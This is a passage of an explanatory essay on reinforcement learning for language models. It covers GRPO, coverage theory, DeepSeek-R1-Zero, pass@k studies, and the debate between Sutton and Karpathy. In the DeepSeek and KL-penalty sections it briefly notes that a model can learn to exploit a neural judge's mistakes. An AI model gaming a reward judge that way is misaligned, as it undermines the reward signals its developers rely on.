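This cycle needs some initial success, and random play in *Montezuma's Revenge* hardly ever earned a reward. The cycle can also leave gaps. For example, self-play did not expose KataGo's weakness with large rings of stones. So the premise holds where the learner already succeeds some of the time and its own behaviour, or somebody else's, keeps exposing its weaknesses.

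Human writing makes early success possible for language models. A model that picked tokens at random would almost never write a correct proof, so rewarding correct proofs could not teach it anything. This is the main reason researchers who accept most of the essay still disagree about where to start.

### Is a language model the right place to start?

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that, over decades of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation kept overtaking methods that relied on human knowledge. He went further in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, where he argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, the model has no goal in the world and gets no feedback afterward on whether its answer was right, so it has no basis for learning once people are using it. He also expects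 researchers who begin with human knowledge to become attached to it.

In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He thinks learning should never stop, and that needing a special term such as "continual learning" shows how odd the field has become. He and his colleague Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations always need updating from real experience.

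Sutton often points to animals, which learn without a library of human text. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in October 2025 that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within an hour or so, which is too soon to have learned how by trial and error, so most of the skill must come from evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy described pretraining as a crude substitute that gives the model a usable starting point before reinforcement learning.

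The comparison between evolution and pretraining has limits, because the human genome is too small to hand down finished knowledge in the way that pretraining does. It has about three billion letters, which is less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. Evolution must therefore supply mostly a plan for building a brain, along with drives such as hunger and curiosity. Sutton can fairly say that language models lack both, but nobody knows how to write such a plan, whereas pretraining works now, as Karpathy can fairly point out.

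Experiments with games are inconclusive because they support each side under different conditions. AlphaZero needed no human games, while AlphaStar relied heavily on them. Part of Sutton's criticism applies more to pretraining than to a model later trained using tests of its code, because failed tests signal that its answer was wrong. His objection that learning stops once people start using the model still applies if its parameters no longer change.

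Raschka takes a middle view, in which pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task. In this view, pretraining and reinforcement learning complement each other, but reinforcement learning has a smaller role than Silver and Sutton give it. They expect trial and error to produce new knowledge, not just to give access to what the model learned in pretraining.

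### Two companies that are acting on the argument

Silver left DeepMind and, early in 2026, launched Ineffable Intelligence in London to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round for any European company. Three of the six senior people who joined later had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know firsthand how much human games can help. In June the company chose Google Cloud for its computing power. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls Ineffable an "anti-LLM" developer and says it intends to build "superlearners".

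Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving Keen, game developer John Carmack's AI company. They want to build a system with a trillion parameters that learns continuously and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Their design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a course of action that lasts for many steps, and the agent is supposed to learn where each option leads and use those predictions to plan (钟, 2026, *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*). Oak Lab's investors include Radical Ventures, Amplify and Sequoia Capital (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*). Sequoia therefore has a financial interest in the ideas it published in its interview.

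One obstacle for Oak Lab is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method he and his colleagues published in 2024, before the company existed. The method regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning, which is still far from building a trillion-parameter agent. So far, both companies have drawn attention for their founders, plans and backers rather than for published results. The best tests of the argument are still experiments on language models that first learned from human writing.

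## How does a language model explore during reinforcement learning?

In most of these experiments, the model explores by randomly sampling several solutions to the same problem. The standard methods keep no record of what it has tried and give no bonus for trying something new.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the randomness in a language model's exploration comes from its choice of tokens. Suppose a model has just read an equation, and assigns 70% probability to a token that begins a factorisation and 2% to one that begins a substitution. At temperature 1, about one attempt in 50 will start with the substitution, and every later token will build on that choice. The model usually receives a reward only when the response is complete.

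### GRPO step by step

Two methods dominate current training, according to Yang and colleagues: PPO and a simpler relative of it called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. GRPO repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one question.
2. A program gives each response a reward, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group.
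4. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A larger advantage has a larger effect.
5. The updated model writes the next groups.

The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are.

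In a group of eight responses with two correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

If only one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of 0.38, and the wrong one has −2.65. GRPO therefore gives a correct response more weight when fewer responses in the group are correct, regardless of whether the solution itself is unusual.

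PPO calculates advantages with a second neural network, often as large as the model itself, which learns to predict the final reward from a partial response. That prediction is difficult when the model may later correct a mistake and change its answer. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each response's reward with the group's average.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't separate good steps from bad ones within a response. If a model makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out and gets the right answer, training reinforces the errors along with the correct steps. If it reasons well for a thousand tokens and then miscopies the answer, training discourages the whole response. Good steps can stand out only over many responses, by appearing more often in correct solutions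 than in wrong ones.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight responses are wrong, every reward is zero and so is the average, which makes every advantage zero. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the reward, even if one response was a single step from a correct proof and another was gibberish. It also learns nothing from the reward when all eight responses are correct, but then it has little left to learn about the problem.

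How often this happens depends on the base model:

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Groups of 8 with a correct answer | Groups of 16 with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% |

If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a task, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts contains a success. At a success rate of 0.01%, only one in 1,250 groups does. Larger groups don't solve the problem, because a group of 16 is about twice as likely to contain a rare success but also takes twice as much computing.

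Pretraining on human writing makes a language model far more likely than random guessing to produce a correct answer. A model with a 0.01% chance of success succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, while choosing tokens at random would produce one particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Many wordings of an answer may be acceptable, which improves the odds of guessing one, but real solutions often run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, which lowers them.

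The figures in the table describe a model at one point in training. A model that fails at a problem at first can still learn to solve it, because practice on easier problems may raise its chances on harder ones.

### What the theory says about the base model

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how good a base model has to be for efficient exploration. The learner can sample responses from a model and send responses to a checker for a reward. The paper counts samples and checks separately because a check can be slow or expensive, for instance when a person does it.

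Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here π_ref is the base model, π* is the best policy, and the maximum runs over all prompts x and responses y. If the best policy writes a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio for that proof is 5,000. Informally, C is the number of responses the learner has to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance, so a high C means poor coverage.

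Earlier theory had shown that a learner that samples only from its current policy may need about C checks. Foster and his co-authors call this kind of sampling passive exploration, and the usual training methods rely on it. In active exploration, the learner deliberately chooses informative responses, much as UCB1 chooses uncertain arms, and can learn with far fewer checks, even when coverage is poor.

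Foster and colleagues' new result is a proof that, in the worst case, every method in their framework has to draw at least about C samples, unless a strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the base model. Choosing carefully which responses to check can reduce the number of checks, but it can't make up for a base model that almost never writes a good response. They also constructed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few checks and a number of samples that grows only polynomially with C. It uses extra samples from the base model to narrow the search to a manageable set of responses.

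When a program can check an answer almost instantly, as in much of RLVR, doing fewer checks saves little compute. Most of the compute then goes to generating responses, which is the part that depends on coverage.

The proofs assume a much simpler kind of training than developers use. Each policy reweights the base model's responses according to a fixed list of features, roughly like training only the last layer of a neural network. The lower bound is also a worst case. Every method needs C samples on some problems, but other problems may take fewer, so a model that improves through related, easier problems doesn't contradict the bound.

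Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step can take much less computation, because the amount needed then depends on how well the base model covers each token rather than the whole response. Similarly, testing one turning at a time at the ten forks took the cart at most eleven trips instead of about 1,024. Restoring a saved position is easy with a language model, since a partial response is just text, but judging whether an unfinished solution is on the right track is hard.

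In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested a similar idea on three small language models, using artificial tasks that required combining simple skills. Some models performed each skill reliably but never produced a complete solution during reinforcement learning, and they failed to improve. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations made the reward reachable, as imitation did for the Minecraft program. The models began to produce some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

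Qu also describes related theory from 2025, in which Chen and colleagues showed that what later training can achieve depends on coverage and not only on pretraining loss. The loss is an average over individual tokens, so two models with similar losses may differ greatly in how often they complete a difficult solution.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example of this kind of exploration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, describes the work. The researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

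DeepSeek gave the model a short prompt with instructions to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags, but no instructions on how to reason. The model received one reward for a correct answer, as in other RLVR, and an equally weighted reward for following the format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. People had supplied questions and correct answers, but no solutions for the model to copy at this stage.

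*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions at each training step. Training ran for 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million responses. The run went through the set of questions 1.6 times, so a typical question got only about 26 attempts. If the model's chance of solving a question had stayed at 0.01% on each attempt, it would have had about a 0.3% chance of solving it during training.

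On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over several responses raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, another set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The base model could therefore already solve many difficult problems some of the time, which gave training many successes to reinforce.

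The model's responses also grew steadily longer, although the training did not reward length. Guo and colleagues report that the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. In one example, it interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait", called this an "aha moment" and re-examined the problem.

Longer reasoning allows a second kind of exploration. Within one response, the model can try an approach, find that it fails and use that information to choose the next, which it can't do across separate samples. OpenAI's GPT-4o usually answered without such long reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a majority vote over 64 GPT-4o responses raised that model's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

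Part of the growth in length came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum response length after 8,200 steps, when both length and accuracy jumped. Use of the word "wait" also rose sharply after about step 8,000. The model had begun to write longer responses well before then, but the new limit makes it harder to treat these late changes as a spontaneous discovery.

DeepSeek also tried to guide the model with a tree search like AlphaGo's, but with less success. Text has many more possible continuations than a board game, and when the researchers limited how many it could examine, the search sometimes got stuck on poor solutions. They also struggled to train a value network that could judge unfinished reasoning well enough for the model to keep improving.

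### Was the reflection already there?

*DeepSeek-R1* presents reflection as something that emerged during reinforcement learning, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found reflective phrases in the base model before any reinforcement learning. Given 500 MATH questions with the same prompt as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-V3-Base produced a fair number of these phrases, including "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek-R1-Zero used them more often, but its more reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate.

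The longer DeepSeek paper partly supports the objection. It acknowledges that the base model had seen a large amount of written reasoning in pretraining, along with web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek counted ten reflective words, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found that their use rose five- to sevenfold during training. We would expect this rise if reinforcement learning strengthened an existing habit. The responses also grew longer, which would by itself add more of these words.

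To check whether gains from reinforcement learning came from copying OpenAI's reasoning models, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before the first of those models. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its original developers had trained to follow instructions. The gain is therefore unlikely to have come from copying OpenAI's models, but the model could still have learned from people, who had been writing out and correcting mathematical working long before then.

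The starting model also mattered in other experiments. DeepSeek's early attempts with a general 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' longer responses tended to become repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math model also improved, so size isn't the only factor. That model's training on mathematics may have made correct solutions common enough to reinforce.

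The origin of these phrases doesn't account for the rise from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers also disagree about whether that rise reflects new abilities or more reliable use of old ones. They usually investigate this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem.

### Why DeepSeek went back to examples

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. Its rewards didn't penalise either fault, and its base model was trained mostly on text in those two languages. R1-Zero was also worse at following instructions than the base model, scoring 46.6% on a standard test compared with 58.6%.

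For the public model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on several thousand curated examples. They sampled solutions from R1-Zero, rather than having people write them from scratch, and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. The developers then used reinforcement learning, another round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

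| | R1-Zero | After curated examples | After first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| Preference test on general requests | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

A model trained to imitate a few thousand examples scored 59.0% on AIME, less than R1-Zero had reached through its own practice. DeepSeek attributes the difference to the small number of examples. The final model was much more useful to people than R1-Zero and scored slightly higher on AIME, but it scored lower on the science questions.

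The first round of reinforcement learning for R1 also rewarded the model for the proportion of its words that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, and so easier to read, but slightly reduced performance on coding. One might expect that reduction if the model sometimes reasoned better in a mixture of languages.

Smaller models gained more from R1's examples than from exploring on their own. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the same base model scored 72.6% after imitating the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had prepared for R1. By exploring, a strong model had produced demonstrations that a weaker one was unlikely to find.

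### The penalty for drifting from the base model

The penalty that many developers add to keep a model close to its base model works like the anchor in the Diplomacy program. Training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference model, usually the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure. A checker that scores only final answers doesn't reward the model for keeping its grammar, its knowledge of history or its ability to follow instructions. The Minecraft program similarly lost later skills when it trained without a penalty. A penalty also makes it harder for a model to drift towards strange text that a flawed judge scores highly.

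The best policy under such a penalty also has the same form as in Diplomacy. As Shi and colleagues write it, each response gets a probability proportional to

π_ref(response) × e^(reward / β)

If correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the best permitted policy gives a correct answer this often:

| Base model's chance of a correct answer | With β = 1 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
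| 0.01% | 0.03% | 69% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero |

With β = 0.1, the penalty hardly affects a solution that the base model finds once in a hundred attempts, but almost rules out one it finds once in a million. The penalty also preserves the relative odds of equally good solutions. If the base model writes a standard proof a thousand times as often as an unfamiliar one, and both are correct, the optimal policy under the penalty keeps that ratio. This helps keep the rare proof from disappearing but also stops it from becoming common.

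The formula explains the exception in the theory of coverage. With β = 1, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was in the base model. The learner therefore needs few samples to find the best permitted policy, but only because that policy is hardly better than the base model.

DeepSeek used a weak penalty (β = 0.001) for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. This let the model move far from its starting point over the run, while the penalty still discouraged sudden changes. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as a balance between room to explore and stable training.

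A moving reference can make a large difference even when the penalty is strong. With β = 1, each period can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most 2.7. Five periods at this limit would raise the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 60%, compared with 2.7% under a fixed reference.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. DAPO, a training recipe that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, leaves it out on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Removing the penalty lets a model change more in response to its rewards, but it doesn't help the model find a solution that none of its samples contain.

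## Does reinforcement learning give a language model abilities it lacked before?

Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero much more accurate on AIME, but average accuracy can't show whether a model solves problems that its base model couldn't. Researchers usually look for such problems with a measure called pass@k.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

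1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one in 30% of its attempts and the other in 1%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
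| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores almost three times as high. With eight or more, the base model scores higher, because it sometimes gets the harder problem right and the trained model never does. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who needs a single answer. Pass@k at large k measures coverage, or how many problems a model can solve within k attempts, and coverage yields a correct answer only if something can pick out the correct attempt.

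### What "new" can mean

People who argue about new abilities often mean different things by the term. A model might solve a problem it never solved in 256 attempts before training. It might combine steps it already knew but had never used together, such as a factorisation followed by a substitution. Or it might learn a step it couldn't do before, even when asked to do only that step.

A claim that a base model can't solve a problem is always based on a limited number of attempts, such as 256, and the model might still succeed with more. A language model gives every token a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that it therefore gives some probability to every finite response, including every correct proof. Suppose a proof is 300 tokens long and the base model gives each token a probability of one half. The model would write that proof about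 once in 10⁹⁰ attempts. Nobody could run that many, but training could raise the probability to one in ten. Whether to call this a new ability or a stronger old one is partly a matter of definition.

How much a failure proves also depends on the number of attempts. A model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. After 8,192 failures in a row, that upper limit falls to about 0.04%.

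### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known comparison. It compared three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base model (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions of each that other researchers had trained by GRPO on school and competition mathematics. Yue and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, up to AIME. They also compared models trained to write code and one trained on geometry problems with diagrams.

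The same pattern appeared in all three areas. The trained model did better with one attempt, but the base model caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then led. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. Even two models known for strong AIME scores, which started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, eventually fell behind.

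A base model might get a mathematics answer right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, each model solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model had sound solutions for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The coding results provide a separate check, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

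On AIME, the base model also solved nearly every problem the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also measured, on only two problems, how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model. They were about as probable as the responses the base model was most likely to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

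Low entropy explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, the trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model. The training method also made little difference. With each of six methods, including PPO and GRPO, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so by this measure reinforcement learning was far from making the base model's occasional successes reliable.

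By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, a method called distillation, solved more problems than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, while RLVR so far has not. But DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model whose own training included reinforcement learning. R1's base model may already have had the abilities that were new to the small model, so the comparison can't settle whether reinforcement learning gave R1 new ones.

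### Problems gained and problems lost

Some researchers replied that earlier training had been too short, and too concentrated on mathematics, for real exploration to begin. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues published ProRL, a recipe for much longer training. Like DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero, it uses GRPO with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is itself updated during training. Liu and colleagues reported that this training expanded the range of problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve.

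Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then checked which individual problems each model gained and lost. An average can hide these changes, because a model that gains ten problems and loses ten has the same pass@k as before. The team gave most models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each problem, depending on the test.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained model solves | Only base model solves | Neither solves |
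|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, and ProRL lost 3.6 for each one it gained. That ratio is a little misleading because the base model had already solved about three quarters of the problems, leaving many more to lose than to gain. ProRL gained 5.7% of the problems its base model had failed and lost a slightly larger share, 6.8%, of those the base model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that a model has more to gain in areas where its base model is weak.

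The gains in reliability were often large. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded in 96% of single attempts and its base model in 12%, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL 30%.

In another test, Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same dataset in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by DAPO, the recipe without a penalty for departing from the base model. With one attempt per problem, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of Minerva and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Across six sets of problems, fine-tuning never reduced coverage, while DAPO reduced it on four. Training from that starting point could therefore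 broaden coverage, but DAPO did not do so.

Training for longer could also make coverage worse. When Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run on a small model, the model's pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, pass@256 rose at some points but finished below its starting value.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, so luck could account for some of the base models' success at large k.

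In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. There were far too many solutions for people to read, so a language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning in each one several times. The researchers reported results by majority vote and by stricter and looser rules.

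Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO with its base model. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised them. The two models differed little on two easier sets, because the base model solved most of those problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers, while Minerva includes a lot of physics and many answers in other forms.

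Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts at a problem. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.26. Under GRPO, attempts with correct reasoning then have an average advantage of about 1.46 and those with flawed reasoning about −0.36, so training favours correct reasoning even though nothing checks the reasoning directly. This works only if flawed reasoning is less likely than correct reasoning to reach the right answer. In their training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, but many of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

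These results don't fit easily with those of Yue and colleagues, who read solutions by hand and found sound reasoning behind most of the base models' rare successes. One reason may be that they read solutions to only a few AIME problems. Another may be that the judge required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model's solution could fail for skipping steps even when its method was right.

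### How much of the gain is presentation?

Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning has little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine how training changed a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Training changed only about ten features substantially, mostly in the layers closest to the output. The features it strengthened responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around formulas.

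The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and also inside a special tag or box. Du and colleagues therefore scored each response in two ways. They also tried adding the strengthened features to the base model's activity directly, without any training:

| | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Base model with the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% |
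| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% |

The score used as the reward more than tripled, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The base model had often worked out the right answer but failed to put it in the box. Overall, Du and colleagues estimate that adding these features recovers about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

They then took 29 GSM8K problems that a related mathematics model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. On average, 23.5% of its attempts were correct, so it could already solve these problems before reinforcement learning.

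On harder problems, reinforcement learning helped much more than worked examples in the prompt. A few examples raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved. On MATH-500, a harder set, they raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning. Longer training also helped. When Du and colleagues continued an apparently finished run for 2,000 more steps, the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning that took much longer to appear than the change of format.

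### Learning to combine known skills

Nobody knows exactly what a base model saw in pretraining, which weakens experiments that use existing mathematics problems. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing tasks. They trained models to apply functions such as f and g separately, but withheld problems that required applying one to the result of the other. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. This is good evidence of a new ability, in the sense of a new combination of steps the models already knew.

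Qu used a similar task. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any ten. Applying both in that order turns 48210 into 82104 and then into 12104. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Qu prepared several versions of each model with different supervised training, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of 150 test problems that a version solved at least once in 64 attempts:

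| Model and supervised training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, one operation only | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, both operations separately | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, both, plus 100 combined examples | 18% | 48% |
| Qwen3, both, plus 300 combined examples | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma 3, both operations separately | 0% | 50% |

The third row shows an increase in coverage, not just in reliability. Qu found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so its ability did not appear from nothing. These rare successes, which Qwen3 lacked, were apparently enough for learning to start.

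In these experiments, no model that knew only one operation learned the other through reinforcement learning alone. But it isn't always clear whether a model has a skill. After 300 combined examples, models that had never practised the second operation by itself could use it within some longer solutions, but almost always failed when Qu asked for it alone.

Studies also disagree about when models learn to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained small algebra problems together so that each needed the result of the one before. If the supervised training had included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without such chains in the supervised training, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.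 One possible explanation, suggested by Gemma's six solved problems, is that the models in the two studies differed in how often they found a combination by chance.

*OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer. Models trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill, but almost always failed on problems that required both at once. Accuracy on problems that required a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

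Practising combinations directly seems to work better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems into pairs, so that the answer to one became part of the next, and tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters got 69% right after training on the pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78% and 58%. These are average scores rather than coverage, so some of the gain may come from better reliability. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but learning those skills separately may not be enough for the combined task.

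Pass@k can miss this kind of learning because it measures whether a model solved a problem, not how. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The paper represents each solution as a tree that shows which numbers the model combined first. After reinforcement learning, models could solve games with more numbers than they had practised on, using tree shapes that had not appeared in training. The models learned balanced trees before lopsided ones, and one kind of lopsided tree remained difficult.

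### Searching for information

Repeated attempts can't easily replace a search that depends on the result of an earlier one. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model first has to look up who the director was. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether reinforcement learning helps more with tasks that need such searches than with mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, with a tool that searched ten paragraphs per question. They gave each model 64 attempts at each test problem, with up to five searches per attempt.

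| 100 test problems of each kind | Base model solves | Trained model solves | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with no search tool and no training | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
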